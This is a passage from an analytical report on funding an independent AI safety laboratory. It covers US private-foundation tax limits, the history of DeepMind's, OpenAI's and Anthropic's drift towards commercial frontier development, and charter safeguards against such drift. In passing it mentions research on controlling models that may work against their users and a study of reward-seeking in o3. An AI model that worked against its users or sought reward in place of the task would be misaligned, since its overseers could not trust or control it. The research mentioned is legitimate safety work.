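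The result depends heavily on how the board is divided. If the trust chose five of the seven directors, the founders' total would fall to about 16%. But the special share has a majority of the votes for every seat the trust does not fill. If the trust chose only four directors and the IRS treated the founders as controlling the other three seats, it could put their total at 43%.

The limit rises to 35% if someone other than a disqualified person has effective control of the company. *Rev. Rul. 81-111* (1981) found such control where one outsider held most of the voting stock and had elected most of the board. Anthropic's trust also elects most of the board, but according to the company's filing, it has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Two founders serve as chief executive and chair of the board. Mowshowitz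 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A foundation would need an IRS ruling before relying on the 35% limit.

None of this would prevent the $3 billion gift. According to an IRS manual (1999), a foundation may always keep up to 2% of a company's votes and value, even when insiders exceed the 20% or 35% limit. The figures in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply about 16.9 billion Anthropic shares, so the 2% limit is about 340 million shares, worth $28 billion at the offer price. The gift would be about 0.2% of the company. Even if all seven founders gave $3 billion each to one foundation, it would hold only 1.5%.

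One founder's full pledge is about 1.1% of the company, and all seven come to about 8%. If three or more founders funded the same foundation, they would together own more than 35% of the Founder LLC, which has seven equal members. The LLC would then probably become a disqualified person itself, and its whole vote would count. The founders could avoid this by giving to separate, independently run foundations or to public charities. The foundation rules do not count siblings as family, so Dario and Daniela Amodei would not be linked merely because they are brother and sister.

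A foundation that receives too many shares has five years to sell the excess. The IRS can allow five more years if the gift was unusually large, the holdings are diverse or complicated, and the foundation has tried and failed to sell them at a reasonable price. Shares in one listed company would be unlikely to qualify, but five years should be enough to sell them. The rule would be a real obstacle only for a foundation that wanted to keep its Anthropic shares indefinitely.

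Donor-advised funds have the same limits. Lichtenberg reports that Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into such funds and still votes them by proxy. The shares are worth about $380 million at the offer price but make up only 0.03% of the company.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.4943-1*, the limits apply only to companies whose business is "not substantially related" to the foundation's purposes. Anthropic would be unlikely to be exempt, because it mainly sells general-purpose AI. A laboratory's own subsidiary might have a better case if it existed to provide safety tools. A foundation may also own all of a company's voting stock if the foundation did not buy any of its stake, the company gives it all the profits, and the donor's family does not run the company.

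### Pay above $1 million

Tax-exempt employers pay an extra tax on almost any employee's pay above $1 million a year. The rate equals the corporate tax rate, currently 21%, as Ropes & Gray explain in *IRS announces intent to issue regulations on expanded executive compensation excise tax* (2026). Congress created the tax in 2017 and at first applied it mainly to an organisation's five best-paid employees. The 2025 tax law extended it to almost everyone on the payroll for tax years that begin after 31 December 2025. EY (2026) report that employers can rely on the IRS's June 2026 notice about the change until proposed regulations appear.

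This matters more to an AI laboratory than to most charities. If it paid 100 researchers $2 million each, it would owe $21 million a year. Under the old rule it would have owed about $1 million, at least in the first year. If it paid 500 people $2 million each, it would owe $105 million a year.

The laboratory can reduce this tax by spreading out when bonuses become due. If a researcher earns $800,000 a year and receives a $600,000 bonus in one payment, their pay exceeds the $1 million threshold by $400,000 and the laboratory owes $84,000. If the bonus instead became due in three equal yearly parts, the researcher's pay would never exceed the threshold and the laboratory would owe nothing. The pay must also be reasonable for the job, but a board may judge this by comparing it with pay at AI companies. If independent trustees make that comparison and record their reasons, the IRS will presume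 that the pay is reasonable unless it can show otherwise.

Researchers who also work for an AI company could create an unexpected tax bill. According to Mondaq, the law combines pay from a charity with pay from "related organizations", such as companies the charity controls. If the OpenAI Foundation ran a laboratory and the tax rules treated OpenAI as under its control, OpenAI shares paid to a researcher employed by both could trigger the tax. The IRS (2026) expects to make exceptions for some people who work few hours for the charity or whose pay comes from a taxable company.

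### Gifts of compute and investments in companies

A company that gives a laboratory free cloud time cannot deduct the market value of that time, because US law allows no charitable deduction for services or for the temporary use of property. A company that donates chips can get a deduction, but since 2026 a corporation has been able to deduct only the part of its total gifts that exceeds 1% of its taxable income. A very profitable chipmaker's gifts might fall below that threshold, in which case it could deduct nothing. Manufacturers can sometimes deduct more than their costs when they give new equipment for research in the physical or biological sciences. That rule does not cover gifts to private foundations, and it is unclear whether alignment research would qualify.

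The laboratory owes no income tax on free compute, and even a private foundation may accept it from a disqualified person. Any conditions attached to the gift are a bigger concern than the tax. If the company providing the compute demanded exclusive use of the results, the gift would begin to look like payment for private research, and the laboratory would have to consider whether the company's benefit was still incidental.

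A foundation could also invest in a for-profit laboratory. The law taxes investments that endanger a foundation's charitable work, but exempts "program-related investments". Their main purpose must be charitable, and making money must not be a significant purpose. They count towards the 5% minimum, and the 20% ownership limit does not apply to them. A foundation with $3 billion could therefore meet a year's requirement by putting $150 million into a company that builds safety monitors.

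The usual test is whether an investor who only wanted profit would have accepted the same terms. Buying shares in a frontier developer at the price venture capitalists pay would probably fail this test. A low-interest loan to a small safety company would have a better chance of passing, especially if the contract required the company to publish its research. The foundation would also have to monitor how the company spent the money. It could not make the investment if its donor held more than 35% of the company's votes.

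### Where the penalties amount to a ban

A laboratory can budget for the taxes on high pay, business profits and investment income, but the penalties in the table are severe enough to work as prohibitions.

| What the law forbids | Who must comply | Penalty | Lawful alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in election campaigns | All 501(c)(3) organisations | Loss of exemption | The donor gives personally, without a deduction |
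| Research mainly for one company's benefit | All 501(c)(3) organisations | Loss of exemption | Publish, and work with several companies |
| Overpaying insiders | Public charities | 25% of the excess, then 200% if they do not repay it | Independent trustees set reasonable pay |
| Buying from or lending to major donors | Private foundations, including operating ones | 10% of the amount each year for the donor, then 200% | Accept goods and services free |
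| Lobbying | Private foundations, including operating ones | 20% of the spending, then 100% | Publish nonpartisan research |
| Paying out less than 5% | Private foundations that are not operating ones | 30% of the shortfall, then 100% | Make grants or do research directly |
| Keeping too many shares in one company | Private foundations and donor-advised funds | 10% of the excess each year, then 200% | Sell within five years or stay below 2% |

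## What became of laboratories founded on safety grounds

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders who worried about dangerous AI, and all three now compete to build the most capable models. OpenAI's charitable status did not stop it from growing into one of the world's most valuable companies. Capabilities drift is the gradual shift of an organisation founded for safety towards building more powerful and more commercial AI. Before endowing a new laboratory, a donor would want to know what causes this drift and whether an endowment would prevent it.

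### DeepMind's terms of sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million and promised to set up an ethics and safety board. The founders said Google also agreed not to use their technology for military purposes. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in an article on the Oxford Martin School website that he did not think Google's offer was the best financially. He believed DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

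Google never made clear who sat on the board. The Economist reported in 2019 that the board would own any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. But in 2021, after DeepMind had tried for years to win more independence, The Verge reported that a council mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

The limits on military work also weakened. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a defence contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). More than 580 employees signed a protest letter, and Alex Turner of DeepMind's safety team resigned.

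In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. The person who now runs DeepMind day to day reports directly to Google's chief executive. Google says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and freedom in its research. The founders won their safety terms when they could still sell to another buyer, but after the sale they were Google employees with little power to enforce those terms.

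### OpenAI's move from donations to investors

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) reports in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it received $137 million in cash. Amazon also gave $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google gave at least $50 million each. Together, these contributions equal about 24% of the announced sum.

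Elon Musk was OpenAI's largest early donor, giving $38 million according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He suspended his quarterly payments in 2017. Sam Altman later testified that this left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*.

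Private notes by Greg Brockman, another co-founder, make it less certain that a shortage of donations forced OpenAI to change. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes them. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for the following year, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He ranked a for-profit company with suitable controls first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting third. OpenAI published these extracts to defend itself in a lawsuit, so they may not be representative. They suggest that a large gift could have kept OpenAI a charity for longer, but also that some of its founders already preferred a for-profit company.

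In March 2019 the founders created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That year the company raised just over $100 million, followed by $1 billion from Microsoft.

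Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the company, and the nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Fortune (2026). When it announced the new structure, OpenAI (2019) said it could create the most value by developing technology, "not commercial products". But by 2020 it had built its first product, because it needed to show investors that its technology could earn money.

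### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Directors had been surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also told some of them that she doubted his leadership. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety" (Fortune, 2023).

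The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 of the 700 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had joined other investors in pressing for his return. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, a sale that Fortune (2023) called "as good as dead" without Altman. The board took him back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

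### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit would have received shares in the new company and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, points out that the proposal gave the nonprofit no explicit role in AI safety.

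Delaware's attorney general began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The table combines the main conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

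| Condition | Weak point |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit's board may choose to give up the shares that carry this power |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Somebody must decide which issues count as safety |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release | Only its chair has to stay off the company's board |
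| At least two of the nonprofit's directors do not serve on the company's board | The others can serve on both |
| California receives 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control | The state would have to go to court to stop the change |

The agreement also requires OpenAI to give its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, free use of the models, research and staff that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. An alignment laboratory run by the foundation could therefore have a contractual claim to access that outside researchers have to negotiate. But the agreement protects the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, so the laboratory might not be free to publish everything it learned.

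The restructuring also removed the caps on profit. Employees and investors together now own about 47% of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

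Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments (Fortune, 2026).

### Anthropic's change of course

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2022 they described it as a "focused research bet". Dario Amodei said that Anthropic needed models close to the state of the art to study their dangers, but that it should not race ahead, build larger models than others or add to the excitement about them.

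By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. That month it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that a company that stops alone lets less responsible developers get ahead. Nine months later Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock market listing ever.

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published its statement calling Anthropic unsafe, based partly on the dropped pause commitment. Anthropic responds to such criticism by arguing that a careful company at the frontier pushes its competitors to be safer. But Anthropic now leads the field, whereas Amodei said in 2022 that it should only keep up.

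Anthropic has kept other limits even when it lost business as a result. Google, OpenAI, xAI and others agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic was willing to lose a large customer to keep those restrictions, whereas pausing while competitors continued could have left it behind the frontier.

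### Laboratories that stayed small

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, helped found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said it would build safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then. It still took on shareholders, who invested about $3 billion within a year. In November 2025 Sutskever said in an interview that he might release systems gradually after all.

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, planned to pay for alignment research with investment and revenue from products. It released a transcription tool but never became a frontier developer. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, became better known for campaigning for limits on AI.

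Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center are nonprofits founded in 2021. Redwood studies how to keep control of models that may be working against their users. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, works mainly on theory. Its evaluation team became METR. None of these groups has tried to build a frontier model.

Redwood and the Alignment Research Center could hardly have afforded to train a frontier model. Redwood's $36 million grant would cover about a tenth of the cost of pretraining a current one. But OpenAI also had too little money for its ambitions, and it responded by looking for investors. Redwood and the Alignment Research Center never needed as much money because they chose questions they could study without the largest models.

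Resolution is a better comparison, because its $160 million grant is larger than the total cash donations OpenAI reports receiving. It still plans no large training runs, though it has existed for only six months. Ai2 has trained models for years and remains a nonprofit, but it was not founded for safety. These examples suggest that the choice of research matters at least as much as the amount of money. It is not yet known whether a safety group with billions of dollars to spend would show the same restraint.

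### How drift happens

The need for capital is the best-documented cause of drift. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, and it spent roughly twice that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A laboratory that accepts investors to reach the frontier will need more of them to stay there. Brockman's notes suggest that capital was not the only cause, since he preferred a company even to a well-funded nonprofit.

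Equity gives employees a stake in their company's growth. The planned share sale in 2023 gave OpenAI's staff a financial reason to want Altman back. He was also popular, so nobody can tell how many would have signed the letter without it. Equity also draws people away from employers that cannot match it. One DeepMind employee told Nolan that colleagues were "just hopping over to pre-IPO labs", hoping to become rich when those companies listed. Google offered some staff large retention bonuses in response.

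Selling products changes how a laboratory judges success. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on Google's failure to prioritize coding, which had become important to customers. One said he had been working 60-hour weeks to catch up. Staff under that pressure have less time for research that does not improve the next release. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence that laboratories do not always put revenue first.

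Fear of rivals can speed up a laboratory even when the threat is not real. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post summarising Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Google declared a "code red" soon afterwards. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime". OpenAI declared its own code red in late 2025, after Google's models had overtaken its own.

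Some founders also believe that leading the field makes AI safer. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its mission requires advancing capability and safety together, and that its pursuit of leadership can inspire others. Anthropic's founders argued for staying near the frontier before they had a product to sell, so the belief is not simply an excuse that companies invented once they had customers. But it is a poor guide to when a laboratory should stop, because every new model creates new dangers to study, which gives the laboratory a reason to build the next one.

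The people who made a laboratory's safety rules could usually change them. When OpenAI introduced its capped-profit structure, it said it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

| Promise | Made | Abandoned or replaced | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral safety board for DeepMind | 2014 | By 2021 | Google |
| No AI for weapons at Google | 2018 | February 2025 | Google |
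| Technology before products at OpenAI | March 2019 | 2020 | OpenAI |
| A cap on OpenAI investors' profits | March 2019 | October 2025 | OpenAI and its investors, with two states reviewing the terms |
| A pause if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind | 2023 | February 2026 | Anthropic |

None of these promises lasted eight years. The list leaves out promises that have survived, such as the nonprofit's formal control of OpenAI, so it does not measure how often promises fail. But a $10 billion laboratory that built on open models could run for 20 years, so its rules would have to last much longer than these promises did.

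### The argument that companies made AI safer

Supporters of the companies can describe the same history as a success. If OpenAI had relied on donations, it would probably have fallen far behind Google and lost its influence over how the technology developed. OpenAI says its first product taught it how much real-world safety differed from what it had expected in the laboratory. The study of reward-seeking in o3 needed checkpoints that existed only because OpenAI had trained a frontier model. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had something the military wanted.

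The companies can also afford more safety research than any charity. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If research uses as much as 73% of that, and safety gets 6% of research compute, as Anthropic roughly estimates, safety receives up to $1.75 billion a year. That is almost nine times the whole budget assumed earlier for a laboratory that works on companies' models.

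Some of this safety work also sped up the race. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. According to Mallaby, ChatGPT's success destroyed the incentive for companies to release models gradually. The companies may therefore have produced more safety research than nonprofits could have, while leaving less time to use it. Nobody has measured how much they shortened that time, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

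The rival reading is most convincing for research that needs real frontier models and least convincing as a defence of each company's decision to go faster. OpenAI could have learned from its users without rushing to beat a rumoured competitor, and Anthropic studied the dangers of frontier models for several years while its commitment to pause was still in place.

### How much a few cases can prove

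A simple rule for estimating a probability from a few cases is

(number that drifted + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2).

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all became commercial frontier developers. Under Laplace's rule of succession, three out of three gives an 80% chance that the next safety laboratory will do the same. Adding Conjecture, Redwood and the Alignment Research Center, which did not, lowers the estimate to 50%. The estimate therefore depends on which organisations are counted, and people remember famous companies more easily than groups that stayed small or closed.

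The formula also assumes the cases are independent, but these organisations influenced one another. OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. If the three companies count as one case, the formula gives 67% without the small groups and 33% with them.

None of the six was a nonprofit with billions of dollars of its own, so the percentages are weak evidence about such a laboratory. The record of why people made particular decisions is more useful. If OpenAI built a product to attract investors, a laboratory that needs no investors would at least not have that reason to build one.

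### Which pressures an endowment would remove

The table applies the six causes of drift to a laboratory with a $10 billion endowment.

| Cause of drift | If it trains frontier models | If it studies companies' models or open models |
|---|---|---|
| Need for capital | Returns within about 18 months | Mostly removed |
| Staff equity | Removed inside the laboratory, but companies can lure staff away | Same |
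| Product revenue | Tempting once the gift runs low | Removed unless it chooses to sell something |
| Fear of rivals | Remains, since falling behind defeats its purpose | Much weaker |
| Belief that leading is safe | Built into the plan | Weaker, though it may want ever more access |
| Rules that insiders can change | Remains | Remains |

An endowment protects the cheaper designs much better than it protects a frontier laboratory. A charity that had spent most of its gift on one frontier model would resemble OpenAI in 2019, with a valuable model, expert staff and too little money for the next step. Its trustees could then argue, perhaps sincerely, that they had to accept investors to continue the mission.

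An endowment kept in AI shares would also bring the equity problem back, which is another reason to sell the shares early.

### Testing the safeguards

A laboratory's charter could forbid it to sell models or access to them. This would be stronger than OpenAI's 2019 statement, which its managers could abandon without asking anyone. But a ban on sales alone would not have covered ChatGPT, the most important release in this history, which was free when it first appeared. The ban would also have to cover public releases and any licence that lets another company sell the model.

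Such a ban would hinder some laboratories. LawZero wants companies to use its guardrail, and a method that nobody can try may have little influence. The charter could allow safety tools and models for vetted researchers while prohibiting general-purpose assistants and agents. Somebody outside the laboratory would need to judge borderline cases, since almost any useful model could pass as a safety tool.

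A charter could also cap the compute that a laboratory uses to train any one model. OpenAI said in 2019 that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". If its charter had included a cap that it could raise only with an outside body's approval, OpenAI would have had to seek that approval before acting on its decision.

A fixed cap on the compute used in each training run would remove the pressure that led OpenAI to seek investors, but the laboratory would quickly fall behind. Suppose the cap is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what frontier pretraining needs today, and the leaders' training compute grows fivefold each year. After two years, the laboratory's largest permitted run would be 4% as large as theirs. A cap set at a fifth of the largest known run would keep the laboratory about a year behind, but its bills would keep rising with the leaders' and it would soon need more capital.

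Either cap would have to count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, because the leading companies now put more compute into post-training. A cap also removes the original reason for a frontier laboratory, so it suits a laboratory that builds its own models below the frontier. A donor who wants frontier training has to rely on other safeguards.

OpenAI's directors already had the power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but they had no way to run the organisation if the staff and Microsoft opposed them. Outside trustees with five years' budget in the bank could pay the remaining staff and hire replacements, and no share sale would depend on one person's return. They could still lose most of their researchers if another company offered them jobs, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff within days.

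Trustees would also need to explain their decisions. OpenAI's directors were reluctant to reveal their reasons for dismissing Sam Altman, which made it harder for employees to support them. A charter could require trustees to publish their reasons within a few days of dismissing a leader or stopping a project, leaving out only what would endanger security or someone's privacy.

Some of the power should lie outside the laboratory. The clearest success of any safeguard in these histories came when Delaware and California persuaded OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control. They had that influence because OpenAI was legally a charity, but they acted more than five years after most of its staff had moved into the company, when investors already had billions of dollars at stake. A laboratory could let the states act much earlier by promising to notify them before it creates a subsidiary, accepts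 an investor or raises its compute cap.

A donor could add a clause that transfers the remaining endowment to another charity if the laboratory breaks its main limits. The second charity would have a strong reason to watch the laboratory, because it could win the endowment in court. Its trustees would have to be independent of the laboratory's donors and managers. The clause would also need precise limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP, because the two charities could argue for years about whether the laboratory had "put safety first".

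The laboratory could be required to spend all its money and close within a fixed period, say ten years. Its managers would then have less reason to seek revenue or investors just to keep it open. A $5 billion gift would support the open-model design for about ten years. None of the laboratories described here has tried this, and the only evidence for it is that organisations under pressure to survive often change their purpose.

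If the laboratory had to close on a set date, staff would start to leave before the end, and it might shut just as AI became dangerous enough to make its work most valuable. An outside body could grant one extension of limited length, but if the laboratory's own board could grant extensions, the closing date would be another rule that insiders could change. The charter would also need to specify what happens to the laboratory's model weights and unpublished methods, because AI companies would be the most likely buyers.
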